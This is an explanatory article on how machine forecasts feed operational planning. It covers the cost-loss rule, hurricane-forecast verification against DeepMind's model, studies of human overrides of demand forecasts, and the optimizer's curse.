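# Machine forecasting in operational planning and people's ability to judge outcomes

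## What does it mean to plan from a machine forecast?

Operational planning means deciding how to use people, stock, equipment or forces over the coming hours to months. A retailer decides how much milk to send to each shop, a hospital decides how many nurses it needs on a holiday weekend, a weather service decides whether to warn a stretch of coast, and a military staff decides which of several plans to put to its commander. Planners commit resources before they know what will happen, so they rely on forecasts, which increasingly come from predictive analytics, the use of statistical or machine-learning methods to predict outcomes from past data.

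*How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports forecast lead times of up to 24 hours for urban flash floods, seven days for river floods and 15 days for cyclones. Google's free flood service, Flood Hub, covers 80 countries and areas where about 460 million people live, according to *IA já antecipa o próximo desastre. E o Brasil, está pronto?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The article appeared in the week of a storm in Rio Grande do Sul that killed people and affected more than 570,000. Weather models had predicted the storm and the unusual size of the area at risk, but an accurate forecast was not enough, because somebody still has to act on it.

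### The parts of a decision

Decision analysis is a discipline that helps people choose under uncertainty by breaking a decision into the available actions, the possible outcomes, and the probability and value of each outcome. *Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013) uses the definition of a decision given by Ronald Howard, who coined the field's name. He defined it as an irrevocable allocation of resources. By this definition, managers who are thinking about buying sandbags have not made a decision until they pay for them.

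Suppose the manager of a riverside depot is deciding whether to move the stock to an upper floor in case the river floods. A flood forecast gives only the probability of a flood. People still have to think of the possible actions (hiring a pump might be better than either moving the stock or leaving it), estimate how much of the stock the move would save, and judge how much losing the rest would matter, which depends on whether it is, say, garden furniture or insulin.

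*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes a similar division between machine prediction and human judgment, which it defines as working out the payoff of each action in each state of the world. For example, a model can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank also needs to know what it costs to turn away an honest customer and what it costs to let a thief through, and finding that out takes time and effort. In the paper's model, better prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as the judging is not too difficult. The paper assumes that only people can judge. That assumption seems weaker now than in 2019, because a language model can draft a plausible table of payoffs from a company's accounts, though a person still has to decide whether the table matches what the company cares about.

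### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple way of putting the pieces together, which dates from the early twentieth century. Let C be the cost of protecting against some harmful event, L the loss that protection avoids, and p the probability of the event. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule by comparing two averages. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Not protecting costs L if the event comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × L. So protecting is cheaper on average whenever p × L is greater than C, that is, when

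p > C/L.

Suppose the depot can pay 20 to avoid a loss of 100. Its threshold is 20/100, or 20%. The forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding, so the manager should move the stock. If the depot has just sold half of the ground-floor stock, the potential loss, L, falls to 50, the threshold rises to 40%, and the manager should leave the remaining stock where it is.

| Action | Cost if it floods | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at p = 0.3 |
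|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stock | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave it, with 100 at risk | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Leave it, with 50 at risk | 50 | 0 | 15 |

The river and the forecast are the same in both cases, but the right actions are opposite. Nobody could tell which case applies from the forecast alone, however good it is. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value"; they gain value by changing what users do.

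L is also harder to estimate than the example suggests. If moving the stock would save only 60 of the 100, the threshold rises to one third, and a 30% forecast no longer justifies the move. Richardson's general version of the rule divides the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. A manager who overestimates how much stock the move would save will therefore choose wrongly even when the probability is sound. In disaster relief, Palmer and Richardson note, L includes human suffering, and the rule works only if somebody is willing to put a number on it. An organisation that could not survive one big loss may reasonably act at a lower probability than C/L. Richardson accounts for this by replacing money with utility, a scale of how strongly the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another.

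Real thresholds vary a lot. In the studies that Richardson collects, C/L is 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. If a road engineer and an orchard owner each face a 10% chance of harmful weather, the orchard owner should act but the engineer should not.

The main argument for issuing probabilities is that a yes-or-no forecast gives every user the same signal, whatever their cost-loss ratio (C/L). Richardson studied five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. When the forecast came from a single model run, users with a C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The centre also ran its model many times and calculated the probability of rain from how often it appeared. These probabilities helped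 a much wider range of users, provided that each applied their own threshold. Forecasts have improved a great deal since then, but any imperfect yes-or-no forecast will suit some users better than others. Probabilities, though, have to be reliable, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

A manager's good decisions will often look like mistakes afterwards. If the depot moves its stock whenever the chance of flooding is 30%, no flood will come seven times in ten, and the 20 spent on the move will seem wasted. Decision analysts therefore separate a good decision from a good outcome. Parnell and Bresnick define a good decision as one consistent with the decision-maker's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties, and a good outcome as an event the decision-maker likes. The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026) describes the habit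 of judging decisions by their results as outcome bias; poker players call it "resulting". The guide's criteria include whether a decision fits the facts and whether it fits the values of the person or organisation making it. A better flood forecast helps only with the first of these.

### Informing, recommending and triggering

How much of this work people still do depends on how the organisation uses the forecast.

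Some organisations use a machine forecast only to inform a person's decision. Most companies start their demand planning from a statistical forecast and then often adjust it by consensus, according to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026) describes how the charity GiveDirectly combined forecasts, including Flood Hub data, with local knowledge to decide when to send people cash in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024. Residents helped to identify flood patterns and watch the water level. By GiveDirectly's count, 3,250 people received payments between 29 August and 6 October, before the floods peaked on 21 October.

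Other systems attach a recommended action to the forecast. Stock-ordering software can turn a sales forecast into a proposed order, which a manager accepts or overrides (an override is any change to, or rejection of, the machine's output). The software needs somebody to enter the retail equivalents of C and L, which are the cost of throwing food away and the cost of an empty shelf. The manager sees the order but may never see those numbers. If the order looks too large, it is then hard to tell whether the sales forecast is high or somebody set the cost of an empty shelf too high.

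A forecast can also trigger action directly. Humanitarian agencies do this in what they call anticipatory action, releasing aid before a forecast disaster strikes. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) agrees on thresholds, activities and financing with governments and aid agencies in advance, then releases the money as soon as a forecast crosses the threshold. By mid-November 2025 the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such schemes in 20 countries (CERF, 2025). Across all agencies, *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (Anticipation Hub, 2026) reports 146 activations in 54 countries, with almost $120 million released.

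When a plan uses a trigger, people still take part in the decision, but they do so earlier. An aid worker interviewed in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes* calls planning the longest and most detailed part of the job, because the teams must settle the triggers, who monitors them, who receives what and when, and how much money it will take. The weakness is that a trigger still reflects the values people had in mind when they set it, even if those values have since changed. If the depot set its trigger at 20% when it had 100 at risk, and has since sold stock so that only 50 is at risk, a 30% forecast will lead it to spend 20 to avoid an average loss of 15.

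Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have standard terms for these differences. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, which the paper measures on a ten-level scale for the later stages. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human.

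On this scheme, a forecast that only informs planners automates analysis but not selection. A recommended order is at level 4 or 5 of selection, and a true trigger is at level 6 or above. The scheme fits the aid triggers imperfectly because it describes only who does what at the moment of action. A framework that a dozen officials argued over for months can have the same level as a default setting that nobody has looked at since installation.

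### Judging outcomes

Whichever way the forecast enters, people remain answerable for the result, and for that they need what can be called judgment of outcomes. It has three parts:

- saying what an action will probably lead to
- saying how good its result was
- saying when a forecast of it is wrong

For the depot manager, these mean knowing how much stock a move to the upper floor will save, knowing after a dry week whether the move was a mistake, and noticing that the river is rising when the forecast is for a quiet night.

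The idea overlaps with situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting their likely future. The manager perceives that the gauge reads three metres and is climbing, comprehends that the yard drain backs up at that height, and projects that water will be in the loading bay by four in the morning.

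A forecasting machine takes over the projection level, or at least most of it. The machine predicts what the river will do, but the manager still has to project what moving the stock will achieve. A manager with a good forecast can act on it without reading the gauge or thinking about the drain, and will usually be right. But if a sensor has failed, catching the error requires perception and comprehension that the manager has gained independently of the machine. Judging the result afterwards falls outside Endsley's definition because it looks backward. It requires values and an estimate of the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the manager had acted differently.

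There may therefore be a trade-off between accuracy now and understanding later. If a flood threatens the depot's full 100 in ten weeks out of every hundred, a depot that never protects loses 1,000 over that time. With a forecast, and a manager who catches its worst errors, the depot protects in all ten flood weeks and in 20 dry ones, and pays 600 at 20 a week. If the manager stops catching errors, each flood that gets through costs 100 instead of 20, so five such floods cancel the saving of 400. That is half of all the floods, and the manager's judgment would have to decay badly to miss so many. But if one of the ten floods would destroy 1,000 instead of 100, missing that one would wipe out what the forecast saves on the rest. Whether relying on the forecast saves money therefore depends not only on its average accuracy but also on whether people who rely on forecasts lose the ability to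 catch errors, and on how much is at stake when errors occur.

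## When do people improve on a machine forecast?

The manager of the riverside depot can catch a bad flood forecast only by disagreeing with it, but people who disagree with a forecast are often wrong. Psychologists have studied this since 1954, when Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical formulas at tasks such as predicting which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude formula, which gives every fact equal weight, often predicts better than an expert who has looked at the same facts. Somebody still has to pick the right facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. One of his formulas predicted how happy couples were from how often they had sex minus how often they argued.

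In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

Meehl also described the standard exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

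Unlike Meehl's clinicians, planners today usually see the machine's forecast before deciding whether to change it. They could always match its accuracy by leaving it alone, so the question is whether their changes improve it.

### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind strength of each tropical storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific at eight points over the next five days. Its forecasters use machine forecasts, called guidance, to produce the final forecast. The centre checks the accuracy of both after each season, which makes it one of the best places to see what people add. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in live operations for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind.

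Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure track error as the distance between where a forecast put the storm's centre and where the centre turned out to be. Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so they also calculate skill, which compares the error with that of a crude baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

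For track, the baseline is a small statistical model that uses only the storm's current motion and the way past storms moved. At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline missed by 190.6 nautical miles on average (a nautical mile is 1.85 km) and the official forecast missed by 53.4. The official forecast's skill was 72%, because its average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's. A forecast as accurate as the baseline scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

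To compare forecasts fairly, Cangialosi and colleagues count only the occasions when every model in the comparison was available. DeepMind's model was not available at the start of the season, so the average track errors below, in nautical miles, leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Pacific, official | Pacific, DeepMind |
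|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had the smaller error from 12 hours to four days, though by only two miles at four days, and the forecasters had the smaller error at five days. In the Pacific, the forecasters were very slightly more accurate for the first day, and the model was more accurate from 36 hours on, with an error 27% smaller at four days. The Pacific forecasters set accuracy records that year at every lead time from 24 hours to five days, and the model still beat them at most of those lead times.

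At 72 hours in the Atlantic, the model's error was 15 miles, or 18%, smaller than the official forecast's error of 81 miles. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's Atlantic lead as slight, and it does look slight on the skill scale, where the model scores 77% and the official forecast 72%. The five-day figures are less reliable because they rest on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

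Two other accounts of the season make claims that these figures don't fully support, one about the official forecast and one about DeepMind's model. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That was broadly true of the older models over several seasons, but not of DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) quotes the meteorologist Michael Lowry calling DeepMind's the best-performing model "that we've ever seen. Period." That is a fair description for track, but for intensity (wind strength), the official forecast had the smaller error at all eight lead times in the Pacific, and the two were about level in the Atlantic.

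The forecasters could also usually see DeepMind's forecast before they issued their own, so the comparison is not purely between people and a machine. In the Atlantic, they would have done better to copy it for the first three days of the forecast period, but nobody could have known that in August 2025, when the model had almost no track record. The forecasters did beat all three of the main consensus aids they already knew, which blend several models into one forecast, at every Atlantic lead time up to four days.

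### Sudden strengthening

Forecasters have done better at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 56 km/h) in 24 hours. These episodes are dangerous because a town that prepared for a weak hurricane can face a very strong one. Cangialosi and colleagues score the forecasts with the critical success index, which divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. A forecaster who correctly predicts five episodes, misses another five and raises three false alarms scores 5/13, or 0.38.

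Over 2023–25, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans and detected a larger share of the episodes. DeepMind's model arrived only in mid-2025, so this result mainly shows people beating older models. But in the Pacific, some models had smaller wind errors than the forecasters in these cases when predicting more than 36 hours ahead.

Hurricane Melissa was the best example of forecasters improving on the guidance for a storm's intensity. Five days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025, it was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, and the centre predicted that it would arrive as a hurricane with 125-knot winds. It arrived with 160-knot winds, 35 knots above the forecast, but Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than all of the guidance up to four days ahead. DeepMind's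 model predicted the storm's track as well as the official forecast did, or slightly better. Reinhart is a forecaster at the centre and Melissa is one storm, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the pattern of the three seasons.

One plausible reason is that forecasters use information that the models use poorly or not at all. Dan Brown, who runs the centre's operations division, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. If so, forecasters will keep their advantage only until a model is given those data and can use them.

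### The 2026 season

The gap in track forecasts seems to have widened in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind's model outperformed the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equal on intensity, and HCCA, a consensus aid that corrects the biases of the models it blends, did better than either. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track in mid-October.

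These scores are mostly for Pacific storms. The Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026, while the central and eastern Pacific had their most active season on record, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). The scores are still harder to excuse than those of 2025, because by 2026 the forecasters had seen a full season of evidence that the model was good, and the centre had added it to some of its consensus aids.

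The Atlantic's one hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Three days earlier, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), the main physics-based models had it heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model pointed to Florida. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, said the official forecast of the storm's strength was 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's. He also said the model had done badly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific. A model can lead by 30% on average and still do badly on storms like Simon. A forecaster who could identify those storms in advance, and follow the model on all the others, would beat it comfortably. Nothing in the 2026 track scores suggests that forecasters can do this yet.

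### Why forecasters accept a larger error

Some of the gap is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth between runs, so forecasters prefer to adjust theirs gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this, because people base expensive decisions on every forecast, such as whether to evacuate a stretch of coast.

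Suppose a model's new run moves the expected landfall 60 miles east, and that seven in ten such jumps are right, while in the other three the storm lands where the previous run had put it. A forecaster who follows the model every time has an average error of 18 miles, which is three tenths of 60. A forecaster who always moves halfway is always off by 30 miles, which is 12 miles more on average. But the halfway forecast is never off by 60 miles, and it never swings 60 miles back after a county has started moving people. By then the county has spent C, in the terms of the cost-loss rule, and can't recover it.

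Cangialosi and colleagues found that, over 2023–25, the official track forecasts at four and five days changed less between cycles than those of the main individual models and consensus aids they examined. A steadier forecast can still be less accurate, as happened with Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had a much smaller track error than the official forecast over the whole storm, but its forecasts jumped erratically while the official forecast edged steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

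There are two objections to giving people much credit for keeping forecasts steady. When a shift in the computer forecast is real, a forecaster who moves only halfway delays warnings to the places now in the storm's path. A computer can also easily steady the forecast by averaging each run with the one before it, so people add something only if they can tell real shifts from false ones better than that average does. The centre's figures measure how steady its forecasts are, but not whether forecasters can do this or whether steadier forecasts lead to better evacuations.

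### Demand forecasts

Companies that forecast sales make far more forecasts than the hurricane centre and have far less time for each. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast, which planners could then change.

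*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of the same research, reports that planners changed about 75% of the machine forecasts. At the food company, they changed 91%. The retailer's four forecasters handled over 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8%. Managers at the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of their time.

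In three of the four companies, the changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. They reduced the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average miss as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. That is a modest improvement for so much work, and the average includes some changes that helped a lot and others that did harm.

Large changes to the machine forecast tended to improve it. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have a good reason, such as a promotion that the software has no record of. Small changes made little difference and often made the forecast worse. Some seemed to be a way for planners to show that they were still doing their job.

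Downward changes were also much more likely to help than upward ones. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600, the planner raises it to 650, and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which planners partly pick up from their colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the three companies had banned only upward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. The calculation benefits from hindsight, and no company could really impose such a ban, because promotions do raise sales. But it implies that the planners lost most of what their good changes had gained.

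When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, the average error went from 32% to 65%, but they were often not trying to predict the most likely sales. If the software predicted 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 because that much stock would cover everything except very unusual demand. Ordering 550 can be sensible, for the same reason that the depot manager may be right to move the stock when a flood is unlikely. But everybody called the number a forecast, so other managers could easily mistake it for the expected sales. Nor had anyone worked out how large a risk of an empty shelf the retailer should accept. Because the prediction and the safety margin were combined in one number, nobody could check afterwards whether either had been right.

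### Profit instead of accuracy

Two field experiments in the car-parts trade measured profit. This is useful because percentage error gives a miss on a cheap gasket the same weight as a miss on an expensive gearbox, and a shop cares more about the gearbox.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a randomised trial by Tarun Kushwaha and Saravanan Kesavan at a parts retailer with stores across the United States. A data-driven tool decided what the stores would stock, and the retailer's corporate buyers, or merchants, could override its decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. The merchants raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but their losses on mature and declining products were larger.

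In the later experiment, merchants could intervene at a different point. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain whose software turns a demand forecast into stock levels. Merchants could change the forecast for some products but not others, and the software calculated the stock levels in both cases. They found that profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could make changes.

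Merchants may know useful things about demand but be worse than software at turning demand into orders. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they can't prove this. The possibility is still interesting because people improving the prediction while the machine does better with the orders is nearly the reverse of Agrawal and colleagues' division of labour, in which machines predict and people exercise judgment.

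The *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"* breaks the result down across 17,476 products and 24 merchants. On growing products, the merchants' changes cut the average squared error, a measure that penalises large misses most heavily, from 5.98 to 2.35. On established products, their changes barely affected it, lowering it from 2.26 to 2.25.

The tenth of products with the highest gross margin supplied 62% of the retailer's gross margin and about two thirds of the profit that the merchants added by changing forecasts. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, their changes reduced profit. Kesavan and colleagues estimate that the merchants would have earned the chain about 7% more from their changes, and saved most of the work, if they had reviewed only the top three tenths instead of everything. The merchants don't seem to have concentrated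 on high-margin products. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones.

The merchants' changes raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on products from small ones, although they did not improve accuracy measurably more on the large suppliers' products. A company that scored its merchants only on forecast error would have missed this extra profit.

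### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

Accounting researchers Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole looked more closely at when overrides go wrong. Their FM magazine article, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, describes a US car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts. A typical store has room for about 25,000 of them. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

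In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that a change might have improved.

Managers' discretion improved stocking decisions for new parts, which had little sales history, and for parts with volatile demand. The odds of an override were also 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. The managers had no explicit measure of the model's performance, so they must have had some sense of where it was weak. But a 10% difference in the odds is small given that four overrides in five were wrong.

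Pressure from store owners made managers' overrides worse. Some of the stores belong to independent owners, who are more careful with cash than the retailer and tend to see the model's recommendations as a way of selling them more stock. Managers removed a part in 37% of their overrides for independent stores, compared with 7% for the retailer's own stores. Many of the parts they removed from the independent stores would probably have sold.

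AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the same research, adds that analysts who specialised in choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. A possible explanation is that information from outside the model matters more than expertise, and somebody who does several jobs may hear more of it. This would fit the summary's statement that the value of human intervention depends greatly on getting diverse information that the model cannot capture.

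### Forecasts of world events

Elections, wars and interest-rate decisions rarely leave long runs of comparable data, so they ought to suit human forecasters better than car parts do. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on such questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the October 2025 update, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. The superforecasters answered in a single round in 2024, and newer models have appeared since the update, so the scores are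 a poor guide to the present gap. The test also compares people and models working separately, so it doesn't show whether an expert who starts from a model's forecast would improve it.

### What a person has to know

A person's change to a forecast brings in information and noise together, and Kesavan and colleagues work out how much information it takes to make the change worthwhile. Let e be the machine's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let a be the amount that the person adds to the forecast. The new error is e + a, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

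var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2cov(e, a).

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. The change reduces the spread of the errors only if

cov(e, a) < −½ var(a).

Suppose the machine's forecast is 20 units too high. Lowering it by 10 cuts the error to 10, but lowering it by 50 makes it 30 too low, which is worse than leaving it alone. A change in the right direction helps only if the original error is more than half the size of the change. People can therefore have accurate private information and still make a forecast worse by overreacting to it.

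The merchants in the 2025 experiment passed this test. The variance of their changes was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. Their changes barely affected the average forecast. This matters because if forecasts are always 5% too high, a retailer can correct them in the software without asking anybody.

Private information is more valuable when data is sparse, which is probably why people did well with new products in all three car-parts studies. Sparse data does not help people who have no such information. *Predictive Analytics Improves Sales Forecasts for a Pop-up Retailer* describes a company selling new, fashionable goods with no sales history, so neither the experts nor the models had past sales to work from. The company ran a trial to collect data, and models that used the results and other information about 508 products beat the experts' opinions. The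 share of items that went unsold fell by about 40%.

People can also forecast better than a model after a recent change, because models are often slow to reflect it. If a rival shop across the road closed yesterday, the manager knows before the closure shows up in the sales history. This advantage lasts only until the change appears in the model's inputs, which happens quickly for some kinds of change. Brown says AI models seem good at picking up shifts in the complex winds that steer a hurricane.

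People can also mistake randomness for change. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. At the car-parts retailer, however, managers helped with volatile products. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that volatility has different causes. If demand for a brake part jumps because of a recall, a manager can find out about the recall. But if online shampoo sales vary randomly from week to week, there is nothing to find out, and people who try will mostly add noise to the forecast.

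People can also be right to depart from the most accurate forecast when they have a goal that the error score leaves out, such as a steady hurricane track or a full shelf. But accepting this argument after the fact is dangerous because it can excuse almost any bad change. The managers who removed parts to please independent store owners were also serving a goal outside the error score, but it wasn't the retailer's goal. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasting the most likely demand first, and only then adjusting it for the relative costs of having too much and too little. If a planner records 500 as the forecast and 550 as the order, somebody can check both decisions after a few months of sales.

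## Why can the plan with the best forecast disappoint?

Planners often compare forecasts of what several plans will achieve and choose the plan with the highest one. On average, that plan will do worse than its forecast, even if every forecast is sound. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

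### How choosing creates a bias

Suppose the depot manager has two plans for flood protection, and each would actually save 50 a year on average. Each forecast is equally likely to be 60 or 40, so the forecasts are unbiased, or right on average. Their errors are independent, and the manager picks the plan with the higher forecast.

| Forecast for plan A | Forecast for plan B | Forecast for the chosen plan | Overestimate |
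|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | −10 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the chosen plan's forecast averages 55, but the plan saves 50. The extra 5 comes entirely from choosing the plan with the best forecast, because a plan is more likely to be chosen when its forecast is too high.

The same thing happens with any number of plans. Let μ be a plan's true value, meaning the expected value that a perfect analysis would find, and let V be its forecast. Call the plan with the highest forecast w (for winner) and the plan that is truly best b. The theorem is that V_w − μ_w, the amount by which the winner's forecast is too high, averages zero or more. The proof in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes only a few lines:

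- V_w ≥ V_b, because w has the highest forecast.
- μ_w ≤ μ_b, because b is truly the best plan.
- Therefore V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The forecasts don't affect which plan is truly best, so the forecast for b is right on average and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side must then average at least zero, and it averages more than zero if the errors are ever large enough to put another plan ahead of b.

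The proof works for errors of any shape or size, but the size of the disappointment depends on the plans and their forecast errors. Smith and Winkler calculated it for equally good plans whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s (a measure of how far off a typical forecast is).

| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
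| 3 | 0.85s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |

If every plan would save 50 and s is 10, the best-looking of ten plans will have a forecast of about 65, an overestimate of about 1.5s. With 30 plans the overestimate is about 2s, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). With a million plans, which a computer can easily generate, it would be nearly 5s.

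Real plans usually do better than this, for two reasons. First, the errors in their forecasts tend to be related. If all the forecasts rely on the same estimate of how often the river floods, they will be too high or too low together, and luck accounts for less of a plan's lead. Second, some plans are truly better than others, so an error is less likely to put the wrong one first. Smith and Winkler tested this with three plans whose true values were a fixed distance apart. At a distance of s, the manager picks the best plan 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54s. At a distance of 3s, the figures are 98% and 0.07s.

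Because of a simulation error, the 2006 paper gave 0.22s instead of the correct 0.54s. A consultant spotted the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a *Correction* with new figures showing that the disappointment is larger and fades more slowly than they had first reported. The old figures are still in circulation, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

The manager may have chosen well despite the curse. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the choice's value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, likewise separates the overestimate from regret, which is how much better the best option would have been. When three plans are equally good, the overestimate is 0.85s and the regret is zero.

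An overestimate can still do harm. A manager who was promised 65 and got 50 may blame the staff who carried out the plan, or stop trusting a forecaster who did nothing wrong. Overestimates also build up when an organisation adds together the forecasts for its chosen plans, because the errors are mostly in the same direction and don't cancel as ordinary errors partly do. If a hundred depots each choose the best-looking of three equally good plans, and s is 10, head office will expect about 850 more than it gets.

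### Correcting the forecast

When some forecasts are much less certain than others, the curse leads to bad choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The typical forecast error was 50 lives for half of the programmes and 200 for the other half. The two groups were equally good on average, but the highest forecast came from the less certain group 93% of the time. An evaluator who ignored that group would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the programme with the highest forecast overall.

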